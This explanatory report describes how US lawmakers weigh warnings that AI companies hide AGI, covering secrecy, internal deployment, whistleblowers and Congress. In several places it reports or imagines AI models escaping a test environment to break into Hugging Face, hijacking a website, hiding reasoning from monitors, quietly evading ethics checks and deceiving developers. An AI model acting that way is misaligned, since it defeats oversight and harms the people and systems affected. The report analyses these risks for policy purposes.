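# How Legislators Respond to Warnings about Secret Artificial General Intelligence

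## What a warning about secret AGI claims, and who receives it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across cognitive work, from programming and legal drafting to scientific research. A warning about secret AGI is a message to an elected lawmaker that a company has built such a system, or is close to building one, and has not told the public. The sender may speak in confidence and seldom offers proof that the lawmaker could check without help. The issue became a practical concern for the US Congress during 2026, as AI companies acknowledged having models stronger than those they sold and some of their employees told reporters that the newest models were too dangerous to release. No government or independent evaluator has publicly confirmed that a secret AGI exists.

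### The vocabulary of a warning

What a warning claims depends on how its sender defines AGI. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines it as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, skill and job. By a lower standard, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, traces part of the disagreement to confusion between how general a system is and how able it is. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely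 articulate.

Some veterans of the field still doubt that current systems qualify. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent machine should not need the entire internet to learn. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the suggestion that AGI had arrived or was about to, but Ben Goertzel, who had been using the model, found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. So a lawmaker who hears that a company "has AGI" learns very little unless the speaker defines the term. On Agüera y Arcas's view, the statement is true of chatbots already on the market, while on the AI Futures Project's view it describes something that no company has demonstrated.

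Superintelligence is a stronger term than AGI and refers to an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In practice, people blur the two terms. Agüera y Arcas complains that many who say AGI now mean superintelligence, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) uses "superintelligence" for any model that exceeds human-level intelligence, but does not specify how far.

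A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An unreleased model is one the company has built but does not offer to the public. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or run AI research. Most authors use this last term only for models that are available solely to the developer's own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. Under the usual definition, a model stops counting as internally deployed on the day it is released, though the company may still use it to help build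 its successor.

Internal deployment matters here because a company can benefit greatly from a model without ever launching it. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statements that its staff widely used its Mythos model in the later stages of development and, by the company's own figures, became four times as productive on average with a preview version. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, with little human involvement. This could happen without any product announcement.

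### What a company can keep secret

A company can hide a model's existence, as the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid their work on the atomic bomb from Congress. In its essay, the AI Futures Project guesses that three to nine months typically pass between the first appearance of a frontier ability and its public announcement.

A company can also sell a model while keeping its abilities or measurements secret. OpenAI did not publish its measurements of perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (lower is better), until 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had hesitated because the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but he decided that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. The figures are far from a full account of what a model can do. The blogger thezvi,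 in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objected that perplexity captures only pretraining, the first phase of building a model, and so misses at least half the picture. The developer may not know the rest either. Pachocki describes training as much less interpretable than ordinary software engineering, and a company may discover what its model can do only by trying it.

The third sort of secret is an accident. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hijacked a German website in May. Company officials had known for weeks and kept it "under wraps", according to the report, which *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) recounted the same day.

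A warning about secret AGI includes two claims, that an undisclosed system exists and that it is generally capable. An accident is only limited evidence for such a warning. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident showed real hacking skill and a failure of control, but it did not establish that any system matches people across cognitive work in general. A lack of incidents doesn't rule out AGI either, since a company could have a far more capable model that has never caused one.

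### Who brings the warning

Lawmakers may hear a claim about secret AGI from an anonymous leaker, a named insider, a company, an outside expert or an intelligence agency. These sources differ as much in what they can know as in what they want.

Anonymous leaks usually reach lawmakers through a journalist. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, relied on more than two dozen unnamed people. A leaker may have worked with the model for months or may be repeating what a colleague said. The journalist can try to find out which, but the lawmaker generally can't. Motives are just as hard to judge. Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profit before safety. That is a good reason to speak up, but someone with a grudge might say the same thing. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that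 Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

If the leakers came forward, members could confirm what jobs they held, ask follow-up questions and, in a formal hearing, put them under oath. But insiders know mainly what their own teams did. The AI Futures Project expects companies to confine knowledge of their latest systems to a few teams, the leadership and security staff. If so, an honest engineer outside those groups would be guessing. Insiders may also be biased if they own shares, hold a grievance or hope for a career as a critic. However, named witnesses risk losing their jobs and being sued, which gives them more reason than anonymous ones to be careful.

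Companies know the most, have the most at stake, and speak to lawmakers in private. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met members of Congress in late July 2026, and The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) lists new models and the Hugging Face breach among the topics. A company that fears regulation or a shutdown has reason to understate what it has built, while one that wants customers and investors has reason to overstate it. PTI's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman told a cloud-computing conference on 1 December that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. A lawmaker who hears something similar in private cannot easily tell whether it is a disclosure or a sales pitch.

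Requests for regulation pose the same difficulty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, urged Congress to slow AI development to make room for safety work. He runs Anthropic, which had listed its shares on the Nasdaq less than two weeks before, and rules he helps design would also bind his competitors. But his company also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. That is a real sacrifice in a race where, he says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is some evidence that he means it.

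An outside expert's forecast rests on public information and reasoning from trends. The AI Futures Project thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train AGI before the decade ends, and predicts that the leaders of the successful project will try to keep it secret. This forecast is about companies in general and gives no evidence that a particular company has a particular system today. Other forecasters read the trends differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argued in November 2026 that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the influential benchmark charts imply, and that the gap had widened since June. He largely left out Anthropic because it had not published data of the same quality. Forecasters on both sides have reputations that depend on being right, and some belong to organisations that campaign for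 a policy.

A classified report comes from the executive branch, usually from an intelligence agency. Its writers can draw on intercepted communications, spying abroad and whatever companies have told the government in confidence, so they may know things that no journalist or academic could. But the lawmaker who reads it is not allowed to repeat it in public or show it to an outside specialist for a second opinion. The report also reaches Congress through an administration with its own policies, and AP reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry.

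The AI Futures Project argues in an essay that a company hiding AGI would want the president to know the secret, because a president who already knew would see a whistleblower as a traitor. If so, reassurance from the executive branch would be least reliable when a company really was hiding AGI. The argument is speculative, and agencies don't always stay silent. In early December, the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint public statement on recent advances in breaking codes, as thezvi noted in *AI #197*.

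Lawmakers can also gather their own evidence. At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four at first refused dangerous requests, but within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan an attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT. The method relies on products that anyone can sign up for, so the GAO could not use it to test a model that a company has never released.

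### How a legislature is organised

The US Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and does much of its work in committees that each cover certain subjects. The party with more seats in a chamber, the majority, chairs its committees, and each chair largely decides which hearings to hold and whom to invite. The senior committee member from the other party, the minority, is called the ranking member and can question witnesses and write to companies but does not control the agenda.

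A hearing is a session in which members question witnesses, normally in public. Committees also question people in private. In early December 2026, for example, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was due to be interviewed behind closed doors by three House panels on the Tuesday and to appear publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on the Thursday, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). If a witness refuses to come, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Some committees let the chair do this alone, while others require a vote or the ranking member's consent.

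It matters a good deal which lawmaker receives the warning. In July 2026, Altman and Huang were due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). Warner could ask them anything, but as a member of the minority he could not compel an answer on his own. Republicans led both chambers throughout 2026. Democrats won the November elections and take control in January 2027, so a Democratic member who hears something alarming in December may want to wait a few weeks for the power to investigate it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the new year.

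A recess can also get in the way, because the chamber suspends its regular sessions and most members leave Washington. When news of the hijacked German website broke on 4 September, the Senate was not due back until the 14th. Congress can also set up a select committee, which is devoted to a single subject and separate from the standing committees, but by early December senators had not agreed on whether AI needed a new committee. In parliamentary systems such as those of the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, ministers sit in the legislature, so a member with a warning can put it to a minister directly. But ministers usually command a majority in the lower house, and the government's own party often holds most of the seats on the committee that would investigate.

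### Where things stand in December 2026

Companies hold stronger models than they sell, which is no longer in dispute. OpenAI's newest release is GPT-6.2 Astra, and thezvi reads a chart that Pachocki published as showing a further gap between it and the company's next internal model. Mills's sources said the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more powerful than the public ones. She also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

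Whether any of these models amounts to AGI is a separate question. Mills wrote that internal models had yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, but that describes superintelligence, and a system well short of it could still meet most definitions of AGI. Amodei says that AI is surpassing people "in domain after domain", which is a large claim but does not cover every domain. *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, a Chinese-language article published by the business outlet TMTPost on 6 September, reported that OpenAI executives thought they were 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal system by the end of 2026. Lawmakers could ask about that date, but the report should carry little weight otherwise.

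Outsiders have not endorsed any such claim. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, the ARC Prize, which runs a well-known test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning. The test's designers said they were not claiming AGI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That model was being released to the public. For models that stay inside a company, the lack of outside confirmation is weak evidence either way, because internal deployments face little external oversight, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Anthropic has recently begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow them in some form.

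## Whether AGI could be built and kept secret

The main published argument that a company could build AGI without telling the public comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project and testified to the Senate in 2026. In the group's April 2025 essay, he reasons that a company may train AGI before the decade ends, that it will use the AGI for its own research before selling it, that its leaders will have reasons to keep quiet, and that very few people outside the company will know. His conclusion depends on every step, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

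### From training to silence

The date is the most speculative step. Kokotajlo argues from general trends, noting that technology has sped up economic growth many times, that many computer scientists and philosophers have expected AGI this century, and that forecasts based on computing power have done surprisingly well so far. Company leaders were bolder. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a primer on internal deployment from the safety research group Apollo Research, collects their forecasts. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, and Google DeepMind considered AI as capable as people at most cognitive tasks plausible by 2030. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the field, gave a wider range of 2028 to 2043. No company had shown outsiders such a system by December 2026, though Amodei's range runs through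 2027.

Hardly anyone disputes that the strongest models exist inside companies first. As Stix and colleagues note, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. These cases show that a model can stay inside a company for months or longer, but they are weak evidence that anyone wanted to hide it, since OpenAI spent at least part of its two delays on safety work.

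It is harder to know whether a company would hold back a model because it was good at AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release a model that could speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep it internal, four expected a release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as company culture. The sample leans towards people who take the subject seriously, since 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part and the team found some of the invitees through their papers on self-improving AI. Most participants used "internal" to mean withheld from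 customers, so the government might still know about the model.

The most common reason they gave for holding back, in 12 of the interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten mentioned computing power, because chips used to answer customers' questions can't run experiments at the same time. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might produce research worth $1 million in salaries. Six raised security, including the risk that a rival would train a cheaper copy on the model's answers.

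A company could act on those reasons not to sell a model and still tell everyone that the model exists, so Kokotajlo also needs a motive for secrecy. He thinks leaders would fear a public backlash, would not want rivals to race harder, and might privately worry that the government would shut them down. Mills found another motive in 2026. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to control their newest models reliably in internal tests, and people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Still, a company would find it much easier to tell a lawmaker that it held a model back for safety than that it did so to win, though both can be true.

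The last step is that few people would know. Kokotajlo expects companies to confine that knowledge to a few teams, and he thinks AGI would let research continue with fewer people than recent secret projects needed. He mentions two Google projects that came to light in 2018: Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. Both needed engineers who might object to the work, and a company that had replaced most of its engineers with AI would have fewer such people.

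### Why secrecy might be dangerous

Kokotajlo's first worry is loss of control. He expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials to decide which concerns to act on. Developers can usually find and fix a system whose goals differ from what they intended, but a system that is more capable than its developers and has wide permissions inside the company might try to stop them noticing. He thinks a single such failure could be catastrophic, and that a hurried, largely automated project would probably produce a few. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that its makers wrongly believe to be safe. His rough odds deserve little weight, since they add up to 95% and include categories missing from his own list.

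Stix and colleagues describe how this might happen in a hypothetical company that tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it more resources and less supervision. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow it down, but whenever it quietly gets around one, its results improve, and training rewards the behaviour. Eventually it routinely deceives its developers. Nobody has documented a case this extreme, but Mills reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a "cover story" to the people monitoring them. Her sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the models.

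The other worry is concentration of power, which applies even if the system does exactly what its owners want. A handful of people could tell it to help them take over the government. Kokotajlo also describes a less extreme case, in which leaders who had made reckless decisions along the way might fear a trial if they gave up control, and could ask the AI how to avoid one. Stix and colleagues add that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk, whereas one carried out by AI might need very few. These arguments are about what people could do with such a system, which nobody is known to have.

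Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought announcing AGI would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway. The AI Futures Project essay proposes a compromise in which companies publish their internal test scores, let at least ten thousand outside researchers study any model in internal use, and explain publicly why they think it is safe. Companies would still guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that terrorists could not steal the model. He estimates that the compromise would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the safety problem.

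Critics reply that the published details would show rivals which line of research to follow and help them raise money. If every company had to disclose these details, the most open one would at least not fall behind alone. But the critics' concern is that disclosure would speed up the whole race, and nobody has measured by how much.

### How a hidden lead could grow

Stix and colleagues explain why a delay of even a few months before release might be harmful. A company can use its best model to help design the next one, which is better at designing the one after that, and so on. Customers see none of these steps unless the company releases something.

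The primer's rough calculation assumes that algorithms now become three times more efficient each year, so that a developer can match today's performance a year from now with a third of the computing. If AI researchers raised the annual gain to ninefold, the company would make an ordinary year's progress in six months, because two successive threefold gains make a ninefold gain. A rival at the old pace would need two years to match the company's progress in one. The primer calls this a tripling of the rate of progress, but measured in time saved it is a doubling. A true tripling would require a 27-fold annual gain, which would fit a year's progress into four months.

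The calculation illustrates the mechanism, but it assumes that the speed-up lasts. Sceptics such as the AI researcher François Chollet argue that returns to self-improvement diminish. OpenAI's figures for 2026 partly support both views. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company's measure of how well its models predict text improved much faster in 2026, and AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. But OpenAI attributed the acceleration mainly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only partly to automation. Pachocki thinks AI's help in building its successors could produce an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027.

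Outsiders might see very little of a company's progress toward AGI. They judge progress from the products they can try and from the chips and buildings that companies buy. Better algorithms need no new buildings, and Stix and colleagues argue that a company could make most of its gains in software. Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company's private use of its models determines which products the public will get and when, and that the law only partly covers this use.

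### A secret intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is the extreme version of this loop, in which AI systems improve their successors so quickly that they soon far surpass people. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. People who follow AI forecasts have discussed in online forums whether a company could go through one in secret over a few months while the public kept using its older models.

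The most interesting argument in that discussion is that AI workers would keep secrets better than people. A company can record everything an AI worker does, erase its memory and prevent it from talking to outsiders. A few trusted scientists could direct thousands of such workers. The company could move its junior staff to other projects instead of dismissing them, since a wave of departures might attract attention, and could use AI to watch for anyone copying files. If a scientist did speak out, the public might dismiss the warning as hype because it has heard so many exaggerated claims.

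Companies can only rely on AI workers to keep a secret if they can control them, and in 2026 they often could not. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July, and outsiders learned far more about those models from the break-in than the company had planned to reveal. A company trying to stay hidden would take a considerable risk by running thousands of agents that behave like this. But better control would remove that risk, so the safety research that companies most need would also make secrecy easier.

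Even people who take the scenario seriously tend to think it somewhat unlikely. The sudden acceleration may be its weakest point, because AI research depends on experiments, which take time and computing power no matter how clever the researcher is.

### What might give the secret away

AI companies spend enormous sums and need customers or investors to pay for them, which makes it harder to keep AGI secret. This argument came up in ten of the interviews that Field and colleagues conducted. A startup founder told them that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the labs must raise another $20 billion every year and investors want to see growing revenue. But a company can sell a weaker model and keep the stronger one. One of the researchers described training a large model, never releasing it, and using it to teach the cheaper models that customers get. Business Today's *'Stop training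 new models'*, a summary of Mills's report, mentions a related idea under discussion, in which companies would offer advanced AI only through limited products for business, science and mathematics. The startup Safe Superintelligence announced that safe superintelligence would be its only product, so investors who accept that plan do not expect to see anything on the market first.

A company can withhold its best model despite commercial pressure, but that pressure still pushes it to boast about the model. To raise $20 billion, it has to persuade investors that it is ahead, and investors tend to repeat what they are told.

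Thousands of people work at the leading companies, and events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that they do talk. The public learned from Mills that staff were afraid of the unreleased models, but she could not give a measurement of what those models could do. If Kokotajlo is right about walled-off teams, leaks will often be this vague, because many staff will know that something is going on but few will know exactly what.

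Companies also let staff disclose results. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his personal website. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a four-page note with computer-checkable code, and reports that Alpöge had asked "Dario", apparently Amodei, whether he could announce it. He called the company's position "a constraint to respect". International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that nobody had yet independently confirmed the proof and that the announcement did not specify which version of Claude he had used. Four days later, Mills reported that it was an unreleased research version. A striking result is hard to keep secret, particularly for its author, but the company's leaders knew about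 this disclosure in advance.

The leading American companies are only a few months apart, according to Amodei. If one of them hides a breakthrough, another may soon reach the same point and sell it. The public would then know what AI could do, though not that another company had got there earlier. Competition makes a secret useful for less time, but it also gives companies a reason to keep one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that companies may grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. Several companies could even hold back similar models at the same time without knowing about each other's.

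Frontier AI companies differ in what they disclose. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that these companies usually treat measurements like the ones OpenAI published in November as trade secrets, and that no comparable figures were available from the others. In a post that thezvi quoted, Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing the information and said it was more than Anthropic had done. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes reveal its position against its own commercial interest. Without comparable figures from other companies, however, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is ahead.

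A large AI data centre is visible from space and uses as much electricity as a city. Nobody could hide the construction of one, but much of that construction would have finished before any secret project began, and the building looks the same whether its chips are serving customers or running secret research. An analyst could estimate how much computing a company's public products need and look for an unexplained surplus, but would have to know how efficiently the products run, which companies do not disclose.

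Governments have other ways to detect a secret model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that a model used only in secret is harder to monitor than a released one, but that it could be discovered through spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers, interviews or hacking. It rates the hacking tools as having medium feasibility within one to three years. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn of a secret American project regardless, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. A foreign intelligence service could therefore learn a company's secret while voters and most of their representatives remained unaware of it.

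**Gradual progress.** If AI improves smoothly, outsiders can guess roughly what the next model will do, and a company a few months ahead would be ahead in predictable ways, such as working on longer tasks and making fewer mistakes. By Pachocki's figures, OpenAI's score, on which lower is better, fell steadily from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. The abilities that came with those scores were much less predictable. An outsider who had all the scores could have predicted a better model in 2026, but not its effect on mathematics. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when, after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in an internal chat thread. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not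 know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

### Total concealment or partial concealment

Total concealment means that nobody outside a small circle even suspects the system exists. This would be hard for companies that employ thousands, raise money constantly and compete with rivals a few months behind. Past cases don't rule it out, because we only know about the secrets that came out. It would be easier with a small human staff, AI workers that reliably obey, and funding that doesn't depend on publicity, but no leading company is known to have all three. A company that did might hide AGI completely for weeks or a few months. Hiding it for years would also require that no rival caught up and no spy or employee revealed it.

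Partial concealment is far more plausible, and a mild form of it already exists. Outsiders know that OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models than they sell, but don't know how strong they are, what the companies use them for or which safeguards apply. In earlier cases, OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for six months and Voice Engine for a little over a year, and the public learned of the German website hijacking about four months after it happened. None of these closely matches AGI, because GPT-4 and Voice Engine were products awaiting release and the hijacking was an embarrassing accident. GPT-4's delay falls within Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months between a new ability and its announcement, but Voice Engine's was longer.

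Whether a six-month gap is dangerous depends on how fast the company progresses during it. At the pace in the Apollo Research calculation, six months of silence would hide about as much progress as a year brings now, and lawmakers who learned of the system at the end would have that much less time to respond.

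## Insiders who warn, and the law that protects them

Someone who works with a hidden model may be the only person able to warn a lawmaker about it while there is still time to respond. Congress reacted to warnings from staff at AI companies in 2023, 2024 and 2026. Outsiders could confirm some of these warnings much better than others, and US law gave little protection to most of the people who gave them.

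### The Q* letter

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and took him back four days later, after more than 700 employees had threatened to quit. Two unnamed people told reporters that several researchers had written to the board before the firing, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), the letter was one item on a longer list of the board's grievances. The report linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which some staff thought might be a breakthrough towards AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

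One source said that Q* solved mathematical problems only at grade-school level, and needed vast computing resources to do so. The result still excited researchers because a chatbot predicts likely words and may answer the same question differently each time, while a sum has one right answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"*, the problems had not been in the training data, so the system could not simply have memorised them. If the sources were right, the researchers were worried about what the method might become.

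Reuters never saw the letter, got no reply from the staff who had supposedly written it, and could not verify what Q* could do. The best corroboration came from one source, who said that Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, had acknowledged both Q* and a letter in an internal message. An OpenAI spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

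Other journalists' sources contradicted the story within days. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that the board never received any such letter. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same in *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), and said it was unclear whether anyone had written one. Both sides could be right if researchers drafted a letter that never reached the directors, or raised their concerns less formally, but nobody has published the document. Elon Musk had also linked to a different letter, an anonymous text supposedly from OpenAI staff that accused Altman of deceit. According to Platformer, the board had not received that one either.

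The project was real, however. Two people who knew it confirmed to a reporter that OpenAI was applying the algorithm to mathematics, though they doubted it was a breakthrough anyone should fear. Later leaks identified Q* as an early name for o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, almost ten months after the Reuters report. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 83% of the problems, against 13% for the company's previous model, GPT-4o. It was the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, so the staff were right that Q* mattered. Nobody has shown that it was AGI or a threat to humanity. A lawmaker who dismissed the whole report because the letter could not be found would have missed an important advance, though the report was badly misleading if taken literally.

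Two months earlier, in September 2023, an anonymous leaker using the name Jimmy Apples wrote on social media that AGI had been "achieved internally" at OpenAI. Altman repeated the line on Reddit, then edited his post to say he had only picked up on a meme. The leaker's post is the most direct public claim of secret AGI so far, but The Decoder suggests it may have referred to Q*, a system that did arithmetic at a schoolchild's level.

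Two lawmakers reacted to events at OpenAI that month. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Intelligence Committee, saw more need than ever for Congress to set rules, according to Axios' *AI may have lost its poster boy in DC* (2023). He was responding to Altman's removal, as the Q* report had not yet appeared. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, spoke on television on 27 November, after the report. "We don't know. We should know," he said of the board's safety concerns, as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Silicon Valley rep calls for OpenAI transparency* (2023). He suggested that House members might send a joint letter or even hold a hearing. Khanna was in the minority, so he could not have called a hearing himself, and there is no public sign that Congress ever wrote to OpenAI or questioned a witness specifically about Q*.

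In August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, cited the Reuters report in two footnotes to a letter to Altman. They used it as evidence that the board had worried about selling advances before understanding the consequences, but they did not ask him about Q*.

### The OpenAI disclosures of 2024

The warnings of 2024 were easier to check, because some of the people who gave them used their names and much of what they alleged was documented. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee. The group wrote that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' abilities and risks that the public does not, and have only weak obligations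 to share it with governments. They added that ordinary whistleblower law was little help, because it deals with illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

The signatories wanted companies to stop enforcing contracts that forbid criticism over risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after every other channel had failed. That last request was the most contentious, because it would let each employee judge when the other channels had failed.

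OpenAI's contracts supported the insiders' allegations. According to Warren and Trahan (2024), the company had routinely required departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who broke the promise stood to lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. For an early employee, those shares could be most of their wealth. After journalists exposed the clauses, OpenAI said in May 2024 that it would stop using and enforcing them. This confirmed the central allegation before Congress sent any of its letters that summer.

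On 1 July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. SEC rules forbid companies to stop people reporting possible securities violations to it, even through a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for such reports and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential and waive the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers. Their underlying concern was AI safety, but they framed the complaint around securities law because it had a rule they could cite. The SEC announced no action against OpenAI over the complaint in the months that followed.

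Warren and Trahan also described a case close to a warning about a secret model. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke up and reporters pressed the company. The claim could be settled probably because it specified a model, a country and a missing approval. Allegations about the quality of safety work were harder to resolve. An anonymous source said that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o, but a company spokesperson said that it "didn't cut corners", The Verge reported.

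Members of Congress responded mainly by writing to the company. In July, five senators, including Schatz, Luján and Warner, sent OpenAI twelve questions. In the last few, they asked what OpenAI had learned from monitoring its models after release, whether it would publish assessments of their effects, and how it would keep the voluntary safety commitments it had made to the Biden administration. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took its role in developing safe AI "very seriously", according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sent his own letter about the non-disclosure agreements.

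Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to the five senators on 31 July. Council, in *OpenAI Reaffirms Commitment to AI Safety Following New Lawmaker Concerns*, describes the letter as full of safety assurances, but Kwon also gave details lawmakers could follow up. He said that staff had been able to use an anonymous "Integrity Line" since March, that the employee handbook banned retaliation and allowed reports to any government agency, and that the company had released everyone from the non-disparagement clauses.

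Warren and Trahan took up those details a week later. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. They also asked which would prevail if the handbook contradicted an employee's contract, since a handbook that permits disclosure is of little use to someone whose severance agreement forbids it. They requested an account of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, and gave Altman two weeks to answer.

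They also noted that OpenAI employees seemed to have aired their concerns publicly only after a product came out. Jan Leike, for example, resigned as a head of OpenAI's safety research in May 2024, just after the company launched GPT-4o, and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". A launch gives insiders a deadline and journalists a reason to call. If a company never launches its best model, staff might hesitate for much longer.

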